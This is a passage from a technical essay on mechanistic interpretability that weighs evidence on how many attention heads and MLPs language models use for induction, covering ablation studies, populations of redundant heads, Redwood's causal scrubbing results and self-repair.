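The comparison shows that an intact induction head isn't enough for induction, but not that the MLP performs it. One problem is that it compares a single head with a whole MLP. Pythia-70M has eight heads in each layer, and each MLP has about 16 times as many weights as one head. Removing that much of a six-layer network would probably damage most of its abilities.

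Zero ablation can also exaggerate how necessary an MLP is if later components rely only on its average output. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) gives an example from the first MLP of a small language model. When the researchers replaced its output with the average over ordinary text, which is the same vector for every token, the previous-token and induction heads continued to work and most of the copying survived. Most of what the heads needed from that MLP was therefore a constant vector.

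The same researchers tested how much of the rest of a trained model the heads depend on. They copied parts of a model trained on 100 million words of English into a model with random weights, then trained the new model on 30 million words. They measured how much each partial copy improved the new model's text prediction, as a share of the improvement from copying the whole model.

| Parts copied | Share of the head start |
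|---|---|
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
| First layer and six random heads from the same layers | 37% |
| The six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% |

The six heads help little without the first layer, so a circuit made only of heads would be badly incomplete. But with that layer in place, the rest of the old model adds only about a fifth of the benefit. The experiment measures a head start on text in general, and the new model's other parts could learn during the additional training, so the 79% does not measure how well the circuit performs induction alone. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that induction depends on most of what the old model had learned.

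MLPs may also act after the heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* proposes that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate "repetition neurons", units inside the MLPs that push the model to continue it. The study's ablations do not establish this hypothesis, but if it is correct, the full circuit would include parts of several MLPs.

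### A small disturbance and its effects

Researchers can also look for the parts involved in induction without removing anything. They can take a sequence of random tokens followed by its repeat, choose a pair A B within it, and multiply the input vector of the first B by (1 − ε), where ε is small. They can then compare every later vector with its value in an undisturbed run.

If the model performs induction, the disturbance should have a strong effect at the second A, one position before B recurs, because the model uses the first B there to make its prediction. For small ε, the change is proportional to ε, so dividing by ε gives a measure that does not depend on the size of the disturbance. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, one can then work out how much of the change each layer contributes.

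Gemma-2-2B (an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters), Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2 XL all show this response at the second A. In Gemma-2-2B, the attention layers and the MLPs contribute almost equally to it. This is the best evidence that MLPs take part in induction on a large scale, because the measurement covers all of them at once without breaking the model.

This result is much weaker evidence that induction needs the MLPs. An MLP processes each position separately, so the first B can affect the MLPs at the second A only after an attention head has brought information about it there. Any MLP that reads the altered vector will then probably change its output, whether or not the change helps to predict B. Half of the response could therefore come from MLPs even if attention heads did all the searching and copying. To find out whether induction needs the MLPs, one would have to hold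 their outputs at the second A fixed and see whether the model still predicts B.

The response also builds up mostly in a band of intermediate layers. So even taken at face value, the result suggests that both kinds of component in a section of the network contribute to induction, not that induction uses every layer to a similar extent.

### Nearly all of the heads

By comparison, there is very little evidence that induction needs nearly the whole network. The closest finding is in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), which studied OPT-66B, an open Meta model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads.

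They gave each head separate scores for prefix matching and copying on random sequences, closely following the method of Olsson and colleagues. They then added up the scores of all heads to get the model's total capacity for each operation.

Bansal and colleagues then ranked the heads by importance for 14 language tasks, such as common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and removed them a tenth at a time, starting with the least important. Most of the prefix-matching capacity remained after they had removed 20% of the heads, and it began to fall steeply only after 40%. Copying capacity fell quickly and steadily from the start. They concluded that even unimportant heads have some ability to copy.

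Bansal and colleagues added up scores from the intact model and did not test whether the pruned model could still do induction, so the steady fall does not show that nearly all heads contribute to induction. The total would have fallen in the same way if the pruned heads' copying had been entirely redundant. The fall also depends on the order in which heads were removed. If a few hundred strong copying heads were scattered evenly through the ranking of 4,608 heads, the total would fall steadily even though most heads did no copying.

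The copying score also overstates copying. It cannot be negative, so a head with no particular tendency to copy still adds a little to the total, and there are thousands of heads. More importantly, copying is only one of the two operations in induction. A head that copies whatever it attends to helps to predict B only if it attends to B, and few heads had high prefix-matching scores, all of them in the upper half of the network. Bansal and colleagues themselves found only a "sparse set" of heads capable of both operations.

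Their results on the 14 tasks support the same conclusion for heads but not for MLPs. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70% of the heads, which left nearly 1,400. With no examples in the prompt, they could remove only about 20% of the MLPs before accuracy fell, and with examples, only about 10%. These tasks require far more than induction, so the figures don't apply directly to induction. But they show that a model can depend on a minority of its heads and most of its MLPs.

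The main evidence against the idea that induction itself needs most heads comes from ablating random heads as a control. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial sequences from context. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect in any of the three models. If induction needed nearly every head, removing these should have seriously impaired it.

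Removing random heads could also have little effect because other heads compensate for the loss. But in the two smaller models, performance was no better than chance once the induction heads were removed, so the remaining heads could not substantially compensate. The remaining heads in the 3-billion-parameter model may have been able to.

None of this shows how many MLPs induction needs. MLPs contain 43.4 billion of OPT-66B's 66 billion parameters, so a model could need only 5% of its heads for induction and still use most of its weights. The ablation in Pythia-70M removed one MLP, and *What Survives the Reset* replaced one with its average output. The case for a network-wide mechanism would be much stronger if induction failed when experimenters fixed most of the MLPs at their average outputs, and much weaker if it survived.

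## The view that induction has few roles, each filled by many heads

Ablating a few heads can badly damage induction, yet most counts find many more heads involved than the two in the toy models. An intermediate view accounts for both findings by proposing that the algorithm has only a few steps, each carried out by a population of heads that do the same job, with no single head essential. If this is right, the two-head mechanism describes the steps correctly but understates the number of heads.

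### Spare heads in a small transformer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found groups of heads filling the same role even in a small model where so many were hardly necessary. They trained transformers with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The researchers drew the labels at random for every sequence, so the model couldn't memorise them. It had to find the earlier copy of the character and repeat the label that followed it, which is induction with images in place of some of the tokens.

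All eight heads in the second layer came to behave somewhat like induction heads. Ablating any one of them made almost no difference, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy from 99.99% to about 98%. Singh and colleagues also tested single heads by ablating the other seven, and the strongest head alone reached about 98% too. Either the strongest head or the other seven together were therefore enough for about 98% accuracy. The researchers warned that studies that only remove heads can overlook this kind of redundancy.

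The first layer had three previous-token heads, which did not pair one-to-one with the induction heads. When the researchers left one head active in each layer, the strongest induction head could work with any of the three, and one previous-token head could work with three different induction heads. The other five heads in the first layer mostly affected what the induction heads copied, not where they attended, a role that is missing from the two-head mechanism.

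Singh and colleagues also trained the model with only one of its eight second-layer heads active throughout training, testing each head in turn. Every head eventually learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model did. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning, even though the finished model could do the task without most of them.

The researchers studied the steps of the algorithm with a method they call clamping, in which they replaced part of the computation with a perfect version from the start of training and watched how the model learned the rest. For example, they fixed one head's attention on the correct label, so that the model only had to learn to copy it. In ordinary training the loss stays flat for a while and then drops suddenly, but with attention fixed it fell smoothly. By clamping different parts, they divided induction into three functions: passing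 identities forward, matching and copying. They argue that the loss normally drops suddenly because progress on one function does little to lower it until the model has made progress on the other two.

Matching and copying also responded to different changes in the data. More characters slowed only the learning of matching, and more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Clamping can't show how many heads a function needs, but it supports the claim that the functions are few and distinct.

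Larger models show signs of similar redundancy. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the training examples that produce them, and compares heads' induction scores after changes to the training data. In Pythia 14M, the scores changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In Pythia 160M, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger, as one would expect if the stronger heads were taking over the weaker ones' role.

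The heads that fill a role can also differ between copies of the same model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed, on a task that included recalling a code word from earlier in the text. Each copy relied on a different group of four to six heads. These heads were in the first layer in one copy and in the last three layers in the other five. In the copy that used the first layer, ablating all four heads lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, but ablating the most important one alone lowered it only to 60%.

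### About ninety readers

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such populations in a larger model. Gao and Gao worked mainly on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, and repeated many of the experiments on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts list up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a made-up label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label.

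In this task, the model has to match a new sentence with earlier sentences of the same class and copy their label. Literal induction can't solve it, because the new sentence has not appeared before. Apart from the matching by class, the steps are much like those of the two-head mechanism, with some additions.

| Role | Heads in Qwen3-4B | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | about 20 | Add the class of each example sentence to the label after it |
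| Repeat detectors | 16 | Register whether any label has occurred twice |
| Query heads | 2 | Encode the class of the new sentence |
| Readers | about 90 | Attend to labels with a matching class and copy them |
| Brakes | 24 | Lower the score of the most recent label |
| Copiers | heads in the last six layers | Turn what the readers have collected into logits |

The writers correspond to previous-token heads, since they store information about what came before a label at the label's position. The readers correspond to induction heads, except that they match on a class instead of a token.

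Gao and Gao tested this with pairs of prompts that differ in one place. They scored each prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class but kept its label, the margin fell by 2.87 nats. Transferring only the keys at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 nats of this drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. So at each label, the readers match on the class of the preceding sentence.

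No single writer accounted for more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of the most prominent writers did no more damage than ablating six random heads. Ablating any single reader also did little damage, at most 0.09 nats. Ablating the top twenty readers together did 0.74 nats of damage, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference.

The brakes counteract the readers. Ablating all 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Without them, however, the model is biased towards whichever label came last. In Llama-3.2-3B, the brakes are almost impossible to find by ablating heads individually. Gao and Gao ablated 288 heads one at a time, and 271 of them moved the margin by no more than 0.03 nats. Yet when they ablated together the 24 heads that looked most like brakes, the margin rose by 1.90 nats.

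The remaining part is a gate that controls whether the readers copy anything. Like the induction heads in the toy models, readers with nothing to copy attend to the first token of the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the repeat detectors detect when a label has occurred twice, and other heads carry this signal to the final position, where it lowers the readers' attention scores for the first token. When no label repeated, one strong reader put 91% of its attention on the first token, and artificially adding the gate signal reduced this to 37%. The detectors supply only about half of the signal, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from.

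### Why one reader is not enough

One might guess that the model needs ninety readers because no single head can tell the classes apart. In fact individual readers can, if weakly. Gao and Gao's explanation is that each head's output is too small. They derive an upper limit on what a head can add directly to the margin:

direct contribution ≤ m · ‖OVΔv‖ · ‖w‖ / ρ

Here m is the share of attention that the head gives to the labels, Δv is the difference between the vectors it reads at the two labels, and OVΔv is the resulting difference in its output. The vector w is the direction in the residual stream that separates the two labels' logits, and ρ is the stream's overall scale. A head can therefore attend to the right place and still have little effect on the answer.

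Gao and Gao measured these contributions in Qwen3-4B and found that no head added more than 0.2 nats. An answer with a margin of 1.3 nats therefore needs at least seven heads, since 1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5. If 1.3 nats is the change when the correct label switches, four heads could be enough, because each could go from +0.2 to −0.2. But it took 14 heads to account for half of such a change and 46 to account for 80%.

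The figure of seven is a little too high. In Gao and Gao's own breakdown, 1.33 nats is the size of the change, while the average margin is only 0.68, which requires four heads by the same arithmetic. More seriously, the limit applies only to what a head writes directly into the answer, and the readers act mostly through later components. The layers with most of the readers contributed 0.14 nats of the 0.68 directly, while attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66. So the limit explains why many heads must write the answer but not why ninety must read the labels, since one reader could in principle pass its result to many copiers.

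Gao and Gao tested whether amplifying a few readers could make up for removing the rest. Ablating 17 of the top 20 raised the loss by 0.89 nats on one set of labels. Multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced that increase only to 0.46, and multiplying it by eight made the loss worse. They concluded that the ablated readers carry information that these three lack, and that it is still an open question why training spreads the work this way.

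The small models also suggest that weak output is not the only reason many heads fill the same role. In Singh's transformer, one head could do nearly the whole task, but several learned it anyway. Gao and Gao trained a four-layer model on a version of their task and found only one or two readers in its last layer. The number of heads filling a role may depend partly on what else the model has available. For instance, the models with a built-in copying head in *Copy-Paste Language Models* usually had only one strong induction head besides it.

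The number of heads filling a role also doesn't grow in proportion to the model. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Gao and Gao found 70, 48, 89 and 103 readers, heads in the upper layers whose individual removal reliably lowered the margin. These were about 16%, 11%, 8% and 9% of all heads.

### Running the circuit alone

Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified are sufficient, which the ablation studies of literal induction did not do. They kept these heads and replaced every other head's output at the final position with its output on a similar prompt.

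They started with 67 heads, or about 6% of the model's 1,152. These covered all the roles but included only the top 20 of the roughly 90 readers. The 67 heads were not enough, and most of the shortfall came from missing heads in layers 20 to 27. After testing the other heads one at a time, they added 12 more, for a total of 79. In a later experiment with meaningful words as labels, they added another 110, bringing the total to 189.

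| Heads kept at the final position | Share of all heads | Margin, symbol labels | Margin, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 100% | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 189 | 16% | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 79 | 7% | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| None | 0% | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. The figures in the table support this for rare words (59%), but the share for symbols is 49%. Keeping random sets of about the same size did no better than keeping no heads.

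The 189 heads produce more than twice the full model's margin. Gao and Gao take this as evidence that, in the layers that matter, the circuit includes everything important for producing the answer. But a faithful circuit should match the full model, and on these labels the 189 heads are further from it than the 79 are. The margin is too large because the omitted heads, on balance, reduce it, so a circuit that matched the model's behaviour would have to include more of them. The larger set does better on the prompts with meaningful labels, where it came within 0.16 nats of the full model's 2.87 on the part of the margin that depends on the examples rather than the meanings of the words.

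The corresponding sets have 122 heads in SmolLM3-3B (21% of its heads) and 163 in Llama-3.2-3B (24%). None of these sets is minimal in the simple sense, since removing any one reader or brake has little effect on the model. Gao and Gao did not test whether each head becomes necessary once others are removed.

These percentages also underestimate what the whole task requires. Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the final position. All 1,152 heads ran as usual at every earlier position, including the labels where the writers store information. The test therefore shows that the 189 heads can read the stored information, but not that they can store it. The late MLPs also stayed active, and removing the other MLPs reduced performance by 1.1 nats on symbol labels.

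On the other hand, literal induction may need fewer heads than this task, because the model doesn't have to work out the class of a sentence to recognise a repeated token. It may also use different heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 16 heads with the highest scores on a standard induction test kept the readers' attention on the first token, and ablating them raised the margin by about a nat. Gao and Gao's results make it plausible, but don't establish, that a large model fills each role in literal induction with many heads.

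### Whether a population is a circuit

Gao and Gao argue that populations are still circuits "in the ordinary sense", because each one reads and writes particular directions in the residual stream. For each task, the writers write along a single direction. On tasks that Qwen3-4B can't learn from examples, such as labelling words by parity, adding that direction by hand at the labels and at the new word raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. The readers respond to a limited set of directions. This set contains 64% of what the two query heads write, compared with 4% for a random set of the same size. So one can describe quite precisely what a population does without listing its members.

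But a direction describes the information that passes between components, not a subgraph, and many components may have helped produce that information. Running a population with the rest of the model disabled requires choosing which heads to keep, so the number of heads matters again. Under the definition of isolability used here, the population could qualify if its list of heads is short enough, but the direction alone could not.

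Someone who thinks that a small set of heads carries induction can accept populations of this kind. Xu's circuit in Pythia 410M is arguably one already. Ablating three of its heads left 0.85% accuracy, ablating eight left 0.10%, and only ablating all eleven reduced it to zero. Xu concluded that induction was spread over more heads in this model than in a smaller one, rather than being weaker. Someone who holds the small-set view can say that eleven heads doing one or two jobs are still a small circuit, and that Gao and Gao's sets are larger because their task is harder. The community of 30 heads that Wang found in GPT-2 small would be harder to reconcile with this view if copying turned out to need all of them.

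Someone who thinks most of the network takes part would probably say that a population is not isolated just because its members have something in common. In the dialogue between Greenblatt and colleagues, one of the sceptics made this argument about neurons that respond to French text. If a model has many of them, they can't all be doing the same thing, so much of their usefulness probably lies in whatever the label "French neuron" leaves out. The same may be true of ninety readers. Three amplified readers failed to replace the other seventeen, which suggests that it is. A circuit that keeps about 60% of the margin also falls far short of the 99% that Greenblatt wanted from explanations of large models.

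In reply to that standard, Nanda said that part of the missing performance may come from the ablation itself, which puts the model in a state it never normally enters. Gao and Gao ran into this problem when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text. Their 67 heads then did no better than a random set, and the two sets differed only when the replacements came from closely matched prompts. Some of the missing 40% could therefore be an artefact of the ablation, although the heads they later added show that some of it was real.

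## How much of the behaviour the two-head explanation reproduces

All three views start from the two-head mechanism and treat it as a fair description of the toy models it came from. In 2022, researchers at Redwood tested how complete this explanation is in a two-layer model without MLPs, where it should be easiest to confirm. The strict version of the explanation accounted for only about a third of what the induction heads contribute.

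### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing outputs inside the model in ways that should not worsen its performance if the explanation is right. For example, if a component depends only on the current token, its output on any other text with the same current token should work just as well.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that one unit checks whether the first number is greater than 3, another does the same for the second number, and a third computes whether either number passed. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass the first check, so the first unit's activations on them should be interchangeable. The third number is irrelevant under this hypothesis, so anything that depends only on it can come from any input.

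The full procedure has four steps.

1. Write the model as a graph of computations, and the explanation as a smaller graph in which each node corresponds to a node of the model.
2. Choose a text, start at the model's output and work backwards.
3. At each node, take every input that is unimportant according to the explanation from a random other text. Take every important input from a text that agrees with the original on the relevant feature, then repeat this step for that input's own inputs.
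4. Measure the loss with all these replacements in place, average it over many texts and convert it into loss recovered.

Making all the replacements at once matters because an intact path can carry information that the explanation omits. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later described the method's core contribution as the single score this gives for a whole explanation.

The induction experiment needed only the simpler kind of replacement, which swaps unimportant inputs for inputs from another text. The researchers paired each text with one other text and kept the same pairs in every test, so that the choice of pairs would not cause differences between scores.

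### The strict explanation

The model had two layers with eight heads each. The researchers used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first. They measured the loss on web text, but only on predictions following tokens for which a simple rule of predicting repeats tends to beat token-pair frequencies. They included these predictions whether or not a repeat actually followed, so a good score also depends on not predicting a repeat when none is coming. The explanations recovered less when all tokens were included.

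The quantity to explain is the rise in loss from 0.160 to 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs come from the partner text.

Let x be the original text and x′ its partner. Let e be the token embeddings and a the output of the first layer, which is the sum of p, the information that the previous-token head brings from one position back, and r, everything else. In the intact model, an induction head's query, key and value all read e(x) + a(x). Under the strict two-head explanation, they read these mixtures instead, ignoring normalisation:

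query: e(x) + a(x′)

key: p(x) + e(x′) + r(x′)

value: e(x) + a(x′)

The query and value get only the embedding from the right text, and the key gets only the identity of the preceding token. The researchers also took the previous-token head's attention pattern from the partner text, which tests whether the head attends to the preceding token regardless of the text.

| Inputs restricted | Loss recovered |
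|---|---|
| Value | 90% |
| Key | 79% |
| Query | 51% |
| All three | 35% |

The value path is close to the textbook account, but the query path is not. The two-head mechanism requires only the current token's embedding in the query, yet restricting the query to that embedding removes almost half of the heads' benefit.

The joint score is much lower because each separate test leaves the other two inputs intact. With all three restricted, the attention score becomes

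(Q e(x) + Q a(x′)) · (K p(x) + K[e(x′) + r(x′)])

This expands into four terms. Only Q e(x) · K p(x), the match between identical tokens, comes entirely from the right text. The other three contain material from the partner text and can pull attention to the wrong place. Even when attention goes to the right place, the head copies a slightly degraded value.

Together, the three restrictions act roughly as if each removed a fixed share of the benefit left by the others. Multiplying the separate scores gives 0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51 = 0.36, close to the measured 35%. If the losses of 10, 21 and 49 points had added up, only 20% would have remained. The low joint score can therefore be explained without any unusual interaction between the paths.

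### Putting paths back

The researchers then relaxed the explanation in stages, allowing more of the original text to reach the induction heads.

| Information allowed | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict two-head explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, at the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the token two back, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
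| Four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| A simplified version of three of those heads for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also some irregular behaviour of the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The rise to 62% came from the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token and so add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads can learn to read the token in this form. The researchers let every first-layer head pass on what it picked up at the current token, and also at the previous token for keys, but still took the attention patterns from the partner text. The query score rose from 51% to 76%. Much of what the strict explanation had left out was therefore the same token in another encoding, which added no new information about the text.

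Allowing the token two back raised the joint score to 76%, probably because the heads sometimes match on more than one token. These three positions were the smallest set tested that captured nearly all of the effect.

Three first-layer heads caused the next problem. They attend to every earlier copy of the current token, such as all the earlier occurrences of "Democratic". Such a head might put 0.3 of its attention on matching tokens when averaged over many texts, although it attends to almost nothing else on any one text. Replacing its attention pattern with one from another text destroys this behaviour. When the researchers left these three heads and the previous-token head intact, the score reached 91%. But this version explains less, because it places no restriction on what the four heads do.

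The researchers therefore looked for a more specific account. A first-layer head takes only embeddings as input, so attending to another copy of "Democratic" produces the same output as attending to the current one. They replaced each of the three heads with a version that attends only to the current token, and took the difference between this version's output and the real head's output from the partner text. The query score barely changed, so the simplification works well. The joint score fell to 86%, mainly because they had also restricted the previous-token head again, which lowered the key score.

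That head behaves unusually at some positions. At "ve" in "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". Other unusual positions are those after "a" and "an", full stops, and the word "to". When the researchers took its attention only from positions of the same type, typical or atypical, the joint score rose to 89%. The detailed post gives 89% in its introduction, while the overview by Redwood Research gives the 86% from the previous version.

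Multiplying the three separate scores predicts every joint score in the table to within two percentage points. This also roughly held for another model Redwood studied, which checks whether brackets are balanced. Two extensions of a basic explanation scored 88% and 84% separately, and 72% together. An explanation made of many nearly correct parts can therefore get a mediocre score overall.

### What the missing 65% consisted of

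The experiment is some evidence that induction is spread out even in a toy model. In the better explanations, all eight first-layer heads contributed, at up to three token positions, and the last explanation also relied on a list of punctuation marks. Shlegeris later wrote in a comment that induction heads are "not the simple circuit which many people claimed", and that these negative results had contributed to Redwood's decision to stop working on interpretability.

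However, the extra paths carry a narrow range of information. From the correct text, the 86% version gives the induction heads only the tokens at the positions they compare and copy from, or up to two places before them. It also ignores how the first-layer heads vary their attention from one text to another. The algorithm keeps its basic form, with recent tokens in the query, preceding tokens in the key and a copied token in the value. So the result is strong evidence against a single pair of heads doing everything, but only weak evidence against induction having a few simple steps.

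Some people who had studied induction heads at Anthropic don't seem to have believed in the strict version either. When the Redwood team described the experiment to them and asked how much loss it would recover, their guesses were roughly right.

The explanations specify which information reaches the induction heads but leave the heads running. A head could do something other than literal matching with that information and the explanation would still score well, so even a score of 89% doesn't mean that researchers understand 89% of what the heads do. Replacing the heads with a program that does strict induction would be a harder test, and Shlegeris guessed 10–20% for that test.

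It is also unclear how high a score should be. A few months after the work appeared, Shlegeris admitted wrongly assuming that the meaning of loss recovered was clear. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a much lower score could mean that the explanation missed various minor factors or that it was seriously wrong. Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by their usefulness instead, for example by whether they help to find inputs on which the model fails. Another commenter worried that causal scrubbing is too strict a test of what counts as a circuit.

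### Whether the ablations cause the loss

A low score might also reflect damage from the test itself, as Nanda objected in the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues. Resampling can introduce misleading information, and it can disrupt cases where one head normally cancels part of another's output. Shlegeris and Greenblatt's side replied that there was no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation might simply be wrong. One participant was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which might help show whether the ablation or the explanation was at fault.

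Redwood chose resampling partly to limit this problem. A borrowed activation is one that the component produces on some text, whereas it may never produce zero or an average. But a combination of natural activations can still be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2·r from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

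Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common intervention methods, but they did not test the replacements that Redwood used. They also stress that a departure can be harmless. If W is the next matrix applied to an activation h, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the output, because W(h + v) = Wh. A departure is harmful when the altered activation triggers a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

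Such a pathway could raise a score as easily as lower it, by producing the right answer in a way the model normally doesn't. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that methods for detecting harmful cases are hard to check, because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Scores can also be too high when an explanation omits components that suppress a behaviour, as with Gao and Gao's 189 heads.

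In the induction experiment, the objection probably explains only a small part of the shortfall. The final version still mixed two texts throughout the first layer and recovered 89%, so mixing does not in itself ruin the model's predictions. Restoring paths also reduces mixing, which might improve the score whatever information the paths carry. If that explained the improvement, allowing more token positions should have kept helping, but it added little beyond the first three. The strict explanation most likely scored 35% because it left out information that the heads use.

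Other experiments are more vulnerable. Gao and Gao's circuit did no better than random heads when averages over ordinary text were used as replacements, but those averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' real outputs as averages over Gao and Gao's own prompts. Even with replacements from their own prompts, accidentally mixing two pairs of labels changed the results by up to a nat. A test that can't distinguish a serious explanation from a random one has clearly failed. Redwood's test at least gave related explanations widely different scores, from 35% to 91%.

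A coding error can distort ablation results as much as a poor choice of replacement. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared two ways of zeroing a head on a task that required copying a repeated pattern. The correct way is to zero the head's output before the output matrix mixes it with the outputs of the other heads. A naive method that did not do this gave effects that had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. With the correct method, the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on new data, and zeroing the top five reduced performance far more than zeroing random heads in 1,000 control draws.

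### Beyond the two-layer model

Redwood's experiment is now four years old, and there seems to be no comparable series of tests for literal induction in a large model. Causal scrubbing is still in use, and Barez and colleagues list it as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. But Shlegeris observed that few people had built on it, partly because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it on many tiny models, sometimes with good results. The computation required is another obstacle, since in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

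Redwood's causal scrubbing test is hard to pass even for circuits in models designed to be easy to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained to have mostly zero weights. Its circuits hold up well under mean ablation but are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing. Activations that should have been interchangeable were interchangeable only on some tasks. Many other circuits have been validated by mean ablation alone, and they might look considerably worse under causal scrubbing.

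*What Survives the Reset* traces the inputs of an induction head in a small language model with MLPs. The head got 53% of its key through one previous-token head and 35% through another. Zeroing both reduced its induction score from 0.70 to 0.01, so the key path looks much like the textbook one, but with two previous-token heads instead of one. The query again matched the textbook circuit less closely, with 51% arriving through the first MLP and 18% through a first-layer head. These percentages don't measure how much useful information each path carries, because the vectors that encode tokens include a large component common to all tokens, which cannot help a head tell them apart.

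The same researchers built four induction heads by hand. Each head's query read the current token, its key read the preceding token, and its value copied the token it attended to. These heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 before any training, so the textbook design is enough to produce the characteristic attention pattern at full strength. This doesn't conflict with Redwood's 35%, because a head can pass the induction test without reproducing everything a trained head contributes to predictions on ordinary text.

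*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a language model's weights into smaller components, also finds that the previous-token step involves more than one head. One head has by far the clearest previous-token pattern, but many others attend substantially to the previous token. Two of the weight components seem to produce this behaviour across several heads. This resembles Redwood's finding that the induction heads use previous-token information from the whole first layer.

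In models with billions of parameters, the nearest equivalent is Gao and Gao's work on matching sentences by class. In Qwen3-4B, the values at the labels in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect of swapping the labels, and the keys carried 82% of the effect of changing an example's class. On the query side, two heads carried 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. These figures are not comparable with loss recovered, because each experiment left the other inputs intact. The query figure also covers two heads, while the others cover nine layers. But the values and keys seem to work much as the two-head mechanism suggests, at least when the model matches on classes instead of tokens.

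The larger model departs more clearly from the textbook account in what happens after the readers copy. In the toy models, an induction head raises the logit of the copied token directly. Gao and Gao transferred the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt in which one example had changed class, which shifted the margin by 1.08 nats. The shift fell to 0.81 nats when they prevented attention heads in the last six layers from responding, and to 0.39 when they also prevented the MLPs in those layers from responding. Only about 36% of the readers' effect therefore reached the logits directly.

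This could not have shown up in Redwood's model, because no layers came after its induction heads. An explanation that recovers 89% in a two-layer model could miss much more in a deep one, even if it describes the heads' inputs equally well. Not every model has the extra stage, however. The direct share was 37% in SmolLM3-3B, but in Llama-3.2-3B the same restrictions did not reduce the readers' effect at all.

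## Whether removing a few heads removes induction

Most estimates of how many heads induction needs come from ablating some heads and measuring how well the model still copies. A weak effect is ambiguous, because the heads may be irrelevant or other parts of the model may do the same job.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Heads are redundant if the model can do without any one of them because the others already contribute enough. Suppose two heads each raise the logit of the right token by 4, and the token needs a boost of only 3 to rank first. Ablating either head leaves accuracy unchanged, though both were contributing before the ablation. In self-repair, by contrast, a component changes its output because of the ablation. A backup head might add nothing to the logit while the main head works, and add 4 once the main head is ablated.

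The difference between redundant and backup heads affects which heads belong in the circuit. Redundant heads take part in induction in the intact model. A backup head that normally does nothing arguably doesn't take part, but a subgraph that leaves it out fails the necessity condition.

Researchers first came across self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 small completes the "Mary and John" sentences. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found it again after ablating entire layers on a set of factual statements, and called it the Hydra effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the repair in the name task to two heads that normally lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have predicted. When the name-copying heads are removed, these two have less to suppress, so they lower the logit less. The backup heads instead attend more to the right name and raise its logit. So even in this one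 task, only part of the repair comes from backup heads doing the missing heads' job.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures the repair by comparing two changes. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components.

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model overcompensated and predicted better without the head. Ablating a head can therefore have a small average effect even when it has large effects in both directions on individual tokens.

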